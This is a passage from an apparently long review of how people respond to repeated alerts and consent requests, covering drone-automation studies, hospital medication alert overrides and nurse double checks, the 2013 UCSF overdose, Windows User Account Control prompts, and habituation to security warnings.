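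| Starting interval | Average interval over the mission | Operators who never changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The averages leave out missions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point. They also don't show how many people kept the original setting or stayed near it. In missions that began with an interval of 30 or 45 seconds, the median interval was the starting value, so a designer who offers a choice of rates should still choose the default carefully.

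Operators shortened the 120-second interval between plans even though this gave them more to do. Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom might explain why people generally could not wait the full two minutes. Operators may also have wanted to keep up with a changing situation. Either way, they did not always prefer fewer requests.

Workload was similar whatever the starting interval, both in busy time and in the operators' own ratings. In the earlier experiment, which used fixed intervals, more frequent prompts made operators busier. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators regulate their work. This is plausible, but it depends on comparing two separate experiments, because everyone in the later one had a dial.

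Performance did not even out in the same way. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in missions that began at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets in missions that began at 45 seconds. The area the vehicles searched did not differ significantly. Overall, the dial did not improve performance.

Oddly, missions with similar workloads had different results. Operators opened the comparison screen about as often on average whatever the starting interval, so more replanning alone does not explain why missions that began at 30 seconds went worse. Interruptions may explain the difference. Utilisation included the time an operator spent comparing schedules, identifying targets and doing other listed tasks, but not the moment spent noticing an alert and deciding to ignore it, or the effort of picking up the previous task again. Both are part of the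 checking task, and frequent alerts would add to them even if the operator never pressed the button.

That explanation is a guess, and one result counts against it. The average interval that operators set did not correlate significantly with any performance measure. If interruptions were the whole problem, people who chose longer intervals should have done better. The starting interval may instead have encouraged a way of working that lasted after operators changed the interval. When it started short, operators consistently replanned quickly. When it started long, they used a wider range of strategies.

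### Changing the division of work during a mission

The dial changed how often the planner prompted the operator, but the computer's tasks stayed the same. A larger change would be to give the computer more of the work when the operator is busy and less when the workload is light. This is called adaptive automation if the system makes the adjustment and adaptable automation if the operator does.

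A system can use signs such as a critical event, a change in the operator's physiology or a drop in performance to decide when an operator needs help. The Air Force researchers' software tracked how well participants did on five types of task and raised the level of automation for image analysis when performance fell. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks than they did with a fixed level of automation. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload.

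A flaw in how the software adjusted itself tended to keep people at high automation, where complacency is more likely. Once the software had raised the level, the operator's results improved because the computer was doing more of the work, so the software was unlikely to lower the level again. In the next experiment, the researchers made it easier for the software to reduce automation than to increase it. This kept participants more involved, and they were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with a fixed level.

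The researchers then tested whether the improvement depended on matching the automation to performance. They divided 24 participants into two groups. The software adjusted the level of automation according to performance for one group and at set times for the other. The groups did not differ significantly. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that any change in the level may help people stay attentive, though the comparison was not exact because the performance-based group had more changes. With 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from good timing.

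With adaptable automation, software doesn't have to guess when someone is overloaded, but that person has another decision to make. The Air Force researchers compared it with their performance-based adaptive system by letting participants change the level of automation for the image task whenever they liked. In *Adaptable and adaptive automation for supervisory control of multiple autonomous vehicles*, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012) report that operator control increased workload but improved detection of changes on the display. Both effects appear to have been small. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants took slightly longer over the image task and were slightly better at a separate change-detection task. They suggest that deciding how much to delegate may itself keep people involved and alert to the unexpected.

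The additional work may therefore have had some value, because an operator who has to decide whether the computer should handle the next images must consider how the mission is going. A prompt that requires only a key press might take less time but leave the operator less aware of the mission's progress.

The level people chose also varied with their personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which they responded only to veto the computer's recommendation, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a middle level that required their consent. The correlation was very strong, but the drone studies' findings on personality are not all consistent. Preferring consent also does not mean that someone is good at using it. Airline pilots strongly preferred it and still missed many conflicts in the simulator.

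Some systems suggest changes to the division of work and make them only if the operator consents. This is a middle course between changing the division automatically and leaving it to the operator to control. Kaber and Riley compared such suggestions with computer mandates, which change the division of work without consent. Suggestions are most likely to appear when the operator is already overloaded, and the operator must then stop to consider them. A mandate avoids that interruption but can leave the operator unsure which tasks are now theirs.

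Whether suggestions or mandates work better may depend on which task the computer takes over. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* applied both to four stages of human and machine information processing. Its hypothesis was that mandates would work better for higher-level functions, such as analysing information and making decisions. This is a reason to test each kind of task separately before using one rule for a whole system.

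### Attention over a long watch

Fifteen-minute missions are too short to show what happens to an operator during a long shift. Much of the research on the vigilance decrement comes from highly controlled laboratory tasks, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Someone supervising several drones has to switch between tasks and usually has help from a computer, so the laboratory results might not apply to this work.

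Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 131 participants operate several simulated drones for two hours. The participants had two surveillance tasks, one more demanding than the other, and the automation was more reliable for some groups than for others. The researchers kept the overall demands low, as they might be on a long, uneventful mission.

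Accuracy on the more demanding task fell over the two hours, especially when the automation was less reliable. Participants also relied less on the automation for that task as time went on. They seem to have found it harder to keep up the effort, including the effort of using the computer's advice well. Growing complacency would probably have made them rely on the automation more.

Participants' state of mind predicted their performance, but their lasting personality traits did not. When the task was more demanding, participants in high distress tended to perform worse. One of the Air Force experiments did find links between several personality traits and performance, but it had only 12 participants and tested many relationships, so some of the links could have appeared by chance. The larger study gives more reason to watch for signs of strain during a shift than to select operators by personality.

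A vigilance decrement can develop even when very little is happening, so a person waiting for one rare consent request might miss something important in it at the end of a long watch. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, Hart studied how operators cope physically, socially and cognitively with long periods of low workload while an automated planner helps them run a group of vehicles. Reducing the number of consent requests relieves busy operators, but it may leave operators on a quiet mission with too little to do.

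### Complacency when the computer is usually right

People can miss a computer's mistakes because of complacency as well as time on task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency, which it links to highly reliable systems, from the vigilance decrement.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how well people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. Forty participants used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a moving marker on target and manage fuel by hand while the automated system checked for faults. They also had to catch any faults it missed.

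For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected roughly a third of the faults the system missed, compared with roughly four-fifths for those with varying reliability.

Some people in the constant group had a system that always performed poorly, so the system's good record cannot fully explain the result. People seem to have stopped examining a system that behaved steadily and kept checking one that changed. This also fits the Air Force finding that shifts in the level of automation might help attention, although changing how much a computer does is different from changing how often it makes mistakes.

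Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also had people do the monitoring without the other two jobs. Detection was very efficient, and the variation in reliability made no difference. The participants in the first experiment could still notice faults, but they had competing work and apparently gave more of their attention to the tasks that could not run without them. Reducing the other work might therefore improve checking more than telling people to be careful.

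The participants in this experiment supervised a system that acted without needing their approval, as they would under management by exception. A consent request would have drawn their attention to each decision, but they could still have answered it without checking for errors, particularly if errors were rare.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a similar pattern with drones. When automation was high, participants appeared to become complacent and missed an error in a route that followed a series of correct ones. With lower automation, the reliability of the routing software affected their performance less because they did more of the work themselves. In a later version of the experiment, participants had to inspect the route on a map instead of just confirming its parameters. This made the task more demanding and made it harder to approve a route from a list of numbers alone.

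Complacency is also different from mind wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* predicted that more reliable automation would make people complacent and so lead to more thoughts unrelated to the task. Among the 16 volunteers tested, all from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, mind wandering did not depend on reliability, but it did affect how engaged people were with the task. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. Still, the result suggests that operators' attention can drift even when unreliable automation gives them good reason to watch it.

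## Medication alerts and double checks in hospitals

When a hospital doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the doctor's proposed treatment, the reverse of management by consent. If the software finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or a clash with another drug, it displays an alert. The doctor can then change the order or keep it, and researchers call keeping it an override. A colleague may also check the drug later, as when a second nurse confirms the dose at the bedside.

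Unlike a pilot judging a detour proposed by a computer, a doctor answering a medication alert made the plan and already knows the reasons for it, but the doctor must still do the rest of the checking. Hospitals also log millions of these answers, which gives them a far larger record of how people treat requests to confirm than any simulator could produce.

### What an override rate measures

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues published a systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), after rising override rates led to doubts about how hospitals were using the alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) lists recent studies with override rates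 of 91, 94 and 96 per cent, and adds a rate of 92 per cent for inpatients at one hospital.

Clinical decision support software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). Across all departments, clinicians overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts.

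A doctor can be right to override an alert, for example when the software warns about two drugs that the doctor knows a patient has safely taken together for years. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, ten of which point to real dangers, and overrides 90. The override rate is 90 per cent whether the doctor changes the ten dangerous orders, for a catch rate of 100 per cent, or changes ten at random, for an average catch rate of 10 per cent.

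Judging whether an override was appropriate requires checking the patient's records. Reviewers did this for 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Although the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, the reviewers judged only 68.2 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

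Whether an override is appropriate also depends on the type of alert, but the pattern varies between hospitals. The patient safety site AHRQ PSNet describes a study of inpatients at one American institution, where nearly all overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate and most overrides of warnings about age or kidney function were not. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers found inappropriate overrides most often among the allergy alerts. A hospital therefore can't simply copy another hospital's list of useless alerts to remove.

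### Repeated reminders

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. Van der Sijs, quoted in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, defined this as a mental state in which alerts have taken so much time and energy that clinicians override relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) noted in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that researchers were using the term for two processes. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation to repeated alerts, which is much the same as habituation.

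Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4 per cent of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further, and the reminders gave clearer results.

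The researchers wanted to separate workload from the number of reminders and from repetition. They measured workload by how many patients and visits a clinician had in a year. They also counted the reminders per visit and the share that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. They put visits, reminders per visit and the share of repeats into one statistical model, along with other factors such as how ill the patients were, to estimate how acceptance varied with one factor while the others stayed the same.

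In relative terms, acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, whether or not the reminder was a repeat, and 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. If a clinician accepts 20 per cent of reminders, the model predicts that a similar clinician would accept about 14 per cent with one more reminder per visit, or 18 per cent with a share of repeats five points higher.

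The yearly number of visits made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against an effect of workload than it seems, because the total mainly reflects how much someone works at the organisation. A part-time doctor can still have a very busy afternoon, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

Ancker and colleagues also found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders that had enough data to follow over time. It was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, who were increasingly likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are not many, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Research on computer security warnings has measured habituation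 more directly.

Clinicians may ignore repeated reminders because they have already dealt with the question, rather than because of fatigue. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent when they had accepted the first one. If a patient has refused a vaccine, for example, a second reminder gives the doctor more work but no new information. This may also explain why acceptance fell with repetition but not with the number of visits.

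Reminders can also come at the wrong moment. In the New York clinics, they generally appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. A participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a record "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to update something else first.

The study by Ancker and colleagues can't show whether extra reminders made anyone's judgement worse, because nobody reviewed which overrides were right. It also compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which simple overload doesn't easily explain. A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring judgement, because expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction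 alerts. The only factor associated with those overrides was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time.

### Involuntary automaticity and the second nurse

Toft and Mascie-Taylor (2005) gave another explanation for failed checks, which they called involuntary automaticity. A person performs a routine check as the rules require but does not see the error. Since the person is not deliberately skipping steps, telling them to be careful will probably not help much, and a signature proves only that the check took place.

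Ancker and colleagues describe a small laboratory study that supports the idea of involuntary automaticity, which means responding automatically without intending to. Clinicians used a simulated prescribing system under time pressure, and some of their wrong responses to alerts were automatic. Double checking by nurses is a larger test, because many hospitals require it for certain drugs and nurses do it constantly. If such responses are common, a second check should catch few errors even when nurses follow the rule.

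For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers distinguished independent checks, in which each nurse works out the answer separately, from primed checks, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result. For example, a nurse primes a colleague by saying, "This is 160 milligrams, do you agree?"

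Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses observed. Nurses performed a primed check for 92.5 per cent of these and an independent check for only 1.0 per cent (36 doses). Although nurses almost always complied, the double checks were not significantly linked to fewer or less serious errors. The estimate was imprecise because so few doses went without a full check. The true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent reduction in the odds of an error to a 21 per cent increase.

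The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the doses that got a second check. A nurse who asks for a check voluntarily may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. But careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the check itself might explain little of the difference.

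These results are consistent with involuntary automaticity but don't prove it, because a fully attentive second nurse can still miss an error after hearing the wrong answer from a trusted colleague. The time the checks took is much clearer, at an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

Earlier research did not establish whether double checking reduces medication errors. Koyama and colleagues' *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review could not show whether one kind works better than the other.

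*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) has since tested independent checks in a randomised trial of 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared simulated doses containing planted errors, with either one nurse checking or two checking independently. Two nurses caught more errors overall, but the benefit depended on experience.

| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
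| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The difference for the less experienced nurses was not statistically significant. But they showed signs of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Their detection rate was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

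If one nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors, and a second nurse's misses are unrelated to the first's, both will miss about 11 per cent of errors (0.337 × 0.337). Together they should catch about 89 per cent, but the real pairs caught 77.7 per cent. Loafing could explain part of the gap. Some errors are also harder to see than others, so even two people working separately will tend to miss the same ones.

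The nurses in the trial had about one chance to catch an error for every two doses. Errors are much rarer on a real ward. An older study cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per thousand medications with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. Nurses who find an error every few minutes have good reason to keep looking, so they were probably more attentive in the trial than they would be on a ward.

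Sometimes people skip the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Skipping the check differs from involuntary automaticity, in which the person does go through it, but a chart that records only that a double check took place won't show which happened.

*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, seems to give only weak support for double-checking every drug. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double checks were not significantly worse than those that checked all drugs, which would be odd if the checks were preventing many errors. Some units may also have started double-checking high-risk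 drugs because they were already having problems.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one, but survived. Robert Wachter, who headed the hospital's division of hospital medicine, describes the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015), which is excerpted on the blog Isegoria.

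The patient weighed 38.6 kilograms, and hospital policy required doctors to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kilograms. His doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 milligrams. The standard tablet contained 160 milligrams. Because the difference was more than 5 per cent, a second policy prevented the pharmacist from approving the order, so he texted the doctor to reorder the drug at 160 milligrams.

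A check on a harmless discrepancy led the doctor to enter a new order. She typed "160" and clicked "Accept". For a child of this weight, the dose box defaulted to milligrams per kilogram, and she had not changed it. She had therefore ordered 160 milligrams for each of the child's 38.6 kilograms, a dangerous dose of 6,176 milligrams.

According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the software flagged the excessive dose each time, but staff kept it. The doctor let the dose through, and then so did the pharmacist, who had to approve every order for the children's wards. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports Wachter's explanation that staff saw the right number and missed the wrong unit. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the order came back with that number. Olson and Sarter's pilots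 may have made a similar mistake when they looked for the change they expected and missed what else the computer had done.

The number of alerts probably made the warning easier to dismiss. Wachter, in a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), writes that the hospital handled roughly 350,000 medication orders a month and that pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of them, which is more than 5,000 a day. Doctors received 17,000 alerts a month. By contrast, Wachter reports from his visit to Boeing that well under 10 per cent of flights produce any cockpit alert.

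The order then went to a robot, which packed exactly the tablets specified. A pharmacist had once checked the robot's work, but the hospital's pharmacist told Wachter, in an interview that Rough Type quotes, that the hospital had dropped that step because the robot was so accurate.

*When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (GBH, 2016) describes how the nurse, who made the last check, thought the dose seemed large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the first pill's barcode instead, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the patient was in a research programme, then gave him the pills.

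The barcode scan could confirm only that the pills matched the order, and the order was wrong. It was in effect a primed check, because it used the mistaken order as its standard. The robot had the same weakness. The hospital had several checks in a row, but those after the pharmacist's approval could not detect this error unless a person questioned the order itself.

"Alert fatigue" may explain why the doctor and pharmacist dismissed the alerts, though they may also have been confident that the order was now correct. It does not explain the nurse's decision, because she had noticed the problem. Neither habituation nor automaticity had dulled her attention, but she trusted the computer more than her own doubt. Fewer alerts might have helped the doctor and pharmacist, but the nurse needed an easy way to check the order with someone who knew the right dose.

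Wachter also considers leaving the unit blank, so that the doctor has to choose it every time. He writes that few systems do this because it would add so many clicks. The choice would have required attention at the step where the order went wrong, but doctors would also have had to make it for every routine order, and might eventually have made it without thinking.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railways use a technique called pointing and calling to try to keep routine checks from becoming automatic. A worker points at the thing to check and says its state aloud. For example, a driver might point at a signal and call out that it is green. In *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) ran five experiments to test how this might prevent errors, including by drawing the eyes to the object faster and by strengthening memory.

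In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, described by the engineering society IEEE EMBS, workers doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no special precautions. *Pointing and Calling*, an article on the technique, reports that the error rate in the institute's experiments on confirmation tasks fell to one-sixth when people pointed and called. If both figures refer to the same experiment, the technique reduced errors to about 0.4 per 100 actions.

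Pointing at the order and saying "160 milligrams per kilogram" would have given a doctor at UCSF a better chance of noticing the unit. But prescribing is more complicated than a simple laboratory task, and a drop in errors during an experiment might not last through years of daily use. With practice, workers could also learn to point and call without looking. Even a careful worker can read a wrong dose aloud accurately and miss the error if the screen doesn't show the right dose.

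## Security warnings and permission dialogs on computers

Most people who answer security prompts on their own computers have no training in security, unlike doctors answering medication alerts, who have years of relevant training. They also have no equivalent of a pharmacist or second nurse to catch mistakes, and the prompts usually interrupt something else they want to do. Security prompts are convenient to study because software can record the answers and researchers can show the same prompt to the same person many times in a laboratory.

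### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft's Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in 2007, included User Account Control, a feature that asked for approval before a program changed the system, for example by installing software or turning off the firewall. Three-quarters of computers had a single account with full administrative powers, and many programs were written to use those powers. Vista started programs with ordinary powers and asked the user before granting more. It showed the prompt on a separate "secure desktop" to stop malicious software from tricking people with an imitation.

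Permission prompts are a form of management by consent, but the person has often just started the change they are asked to approve. Someone who opens an installer and then sees a prompt has already decided to install the program. One user complained to Microsoft about being "asked if I want to do what I just told the computer to do." The prompt is most useful when a program tries to do something the person did not ask for, but the two cases can look much alike.

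In *User Account Control* (2008), written while Microsoft was building Windows 7, company vice president Fathi reported that in Windows Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. A session lasted from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours. The prompts came from 775,312 different programs, many of which did not need administrative powers at all. By August 2008, software companies had improved their products, and the number of programs causing prompts had fallen to 168,149.

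That is a fall of 78 per cent, but the share of sessions with a prompt fell only from 50 to 33 per cent, partly because Windows itself produced about 40 per cent of all prompts. After an update called Service Pack 1, Windows components made up 29 of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts. People who downloaded a program with Microsoft's browser often had to answer two prompts in a row, one from the browser and one from Windows.

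Home users with administrator accounts approved 89 per cent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 per cent after the update. Like the override rates in hospitals, these figures don't show how many of the answers were wrong. Approval did not fall as prompts became rarer, but users' greater practice by then and a changed mix of programs may also have affected the rate.

A laboratory study at Microsoft gives better evidence of nominal approval. Only 13 per cent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were responding out of habit because there were so many prompts. He also admitted that the prompts were hard to decipher, and when Microsoft tested new designs, 83 per cent of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared. This suggests that poor wording was a large part of the problem,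 although the new designs also had the advantage that participants had not yet seen them often enough to respond out of habit.

### What Microsoft changed in Windows 7

In January 2009, Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* described four settings for Windows 7, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts. The new default showed a prompt only when a program tried to change the computer, not when people changed Windows settings themselves. This standing rule approved a whole class of changes in advance. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that people with ordinary accounts could do more tasks without an administrator's approval. Computerworld reported the company's claim that people would see 29 per cent fewer prompts than in Vista.

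The rule depends on Windows being able to tell whether a person or a program started a change. Several readers who commented on Microsoft's announcement asked how Windows would do this, because malicious software might imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes. The distinction mattered less in Vista, which showed the prompt on the secure desktop in either case.

Neither of Microsoft's two posts gives the number of harmful changes that people refused, so the company could show that it had reduced interruptions, but not whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully.

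### Measuring habituation

Fathi suspected habit, but an approval rate can't confirm it. Measuring habituation requires showing people the same thing repeatedly and recording how their response changes. Few earlier studies of security warnings did this. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven, seven of which only inferred habituation. In one of those seven, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 per cent of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have been right, but people sometimes misjudge why they did something.

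The group, based at Brigham Young University, used two more direct measures. The first is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in some areas is weaker when someone sees the same picture again. The second is eye tracking, which records fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations when they look at a picture they have seen before.

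*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an early fMRI study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures. But the study could not show what happens after a night away from the computer, and habituation normally wears off somewhat during a break.

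Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Each day the participants saw 260 pictures for three seconds each, including 40 warnings that appeared four times each, and rated how severe each warning was. The researchers also mixed in 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day. Tiredness should weaken the response to new and repeated pictures alike, so comparing the two helped to separate tiredness from habituation.

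Attention fell both within each session and over the week. The average number of fixations on a warning dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. By a rough calculation from the researchers' estimates, the number fell by about three-quarters of a fixation over a warning's four showings in a session, then rose by a little over a third of a fixation by the next day, so people recovered about half of the loss. The brain scans also showed recovery between days, except before the last session.

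Half of the warnings, which the researchers call polymorphic, changed their appearance each time. They might include a symbol, have a red background, jiggle, or grow larger as they appeared. Responses to them fell more slowly than responses to the other half, both within a day and over the week, but did not recover any better overnight.

Seeing 160 security warnings a day in a scanner is unlike normal computer use, and the number of eye fixations does not measure judgement. Someone who recognises a warning at a glance may look at it less and still make the right choice. The researchers needed to find out whether people who paid less attention also made worse decisions.

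### App permissions over three weeks

In their second experiment, Vance and colleagues asked students to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks, using their own Android phones. The students believed that the study was about how people rank apps, and did not know that the researchers had built the app store they were using. Before each download, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested.

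The researchers prohibited apps that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or deleting photos. Participants had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they began, and those who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing their course credit. The researchers had defined in advance which requests were bad, so the share of those requests that participants refused is a catch rate.

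One group always saw the same warning, while the other saw a warning that changed each time, using 16 variations that the researchers introduced a few at a time to keep them unfamiliar. Both groups began by refusing 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the refusal rate was 55 per cent in the group with the fixed warning and 76 per cent in the group with the changing warning.

The decline occurred even though participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7 per cent with the fixed design and 1.2 per cent with the changing one. A typical participant saw about 70 warnings, enough for these small reductions to add up. A break of a day or more seemed to help people recover some of their caution, but the estimate was imprecise.

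Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Participants who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. They may also have grown tired of the task, because refusing an app meant finding another one to review. Vance and colleagues point out that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the fixed group did much worse. This is good evidence that the warnings' appearance mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the fixed group's 32-point fall came from habituation and how much from the other causes.

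The researchers followed people for only three weeks, and the group with changing warnings was still getting worse. A changing prompt might also make it harder to learn what a genuine one looks like, which would matter for a system such as Windows that has to guard against fake prompts.

### Consent learned from other dialogs

People can approve a dialog carelessly the first time they see it if they have learned to do so elsewhere. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested this in *Trained to accept?* with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Each user saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog, which differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. The researchers used response time and whether users opened the online help as signs of how carefully they had considered the request.

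In a study by Böhme and Köpsell, people accepted a dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology would suggest the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell believe people had become used to accepting licence agreements in order to use a program, and treated anything similar the same way.

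Part of this result has a simpler explanation. A button that makes clear the choice is voluntary also tells people they can say no, and some presumably wanted to. But if the researchers are right, one company's prompts can make another's less effective. People who see only one request a year from a program may still accept it by reflex if it looks like the hundreds they have accepted from other programs.

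In a later study of website cookie dialogs, *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found that people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than people who did not. They were also less able to recall what they had chosen and regretted it more often. Poor recall combined with regret is another sign that an approval was probably uninformed.

Some people don't notice a request at all. In the early 2010s, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted when someone installed it, and the person could cancel the installation if the permissions seemed excessive. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study, which were done to find out whether people used this opportunity. According to slides by Egelman (2012), a co-author, 17 per cent of the laboratory participants looked at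 the permissions during installation, and 42 per cent were unaware that permissions existed. In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they looked at them.

These phone users did much worse than the participants in the later app-store experiment, who refused 87 per cent of risky apps at the start. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is probably mainly due to how well the participants were prepared. The students in the app-store experiment knew which four permissions to look for and had a reason to look. An ordinary phone user in 2012 had to work out what each permission meant and whether the app needed it. Many of those who ignored the list may never have paid attention to such lists, and showing them fewer would not have taught them how to interpret one.

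### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013, many security researchers believed that people would click through almost any warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this belief with records of about 25.4 million warnings from the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The records came from people who were browsing as usual and had agreed to share usage data.

There were three kinds of warnings. A malware warning appears when a site may infect the computer, a phishing warning when a site may be trying to trick people into giving away information, and a certificate warning when the browser can't confirm the site's identity. A certificate warning could mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up the server badly. All three kinds filled the whole page, and people had to click through them to continue.

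| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost never false alarms, so the share that people heed is close to the share of real threats they avoid. People heeded about 93 per cent of Firefox's malware warnings, far more than would be expected if users were oblivious to them. In earlier laboratory studies, 55 to 80 per cent of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning. In one of those studies, more than 40 per cent of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

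People also showed signs of fatigue with certificate warnings. In Chrome, the most common certificate error was an issuer that the browser did not trust. People clicked through 81.8 per cent of these warnings, compared with 57.4 per cent for expired certificates, which were much rarer. They also clicked through the common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but the errors themselves could explain some of the difference. An expired certificate may surprise someone who has visited the site before without a warning, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer shows the warning on every visit.

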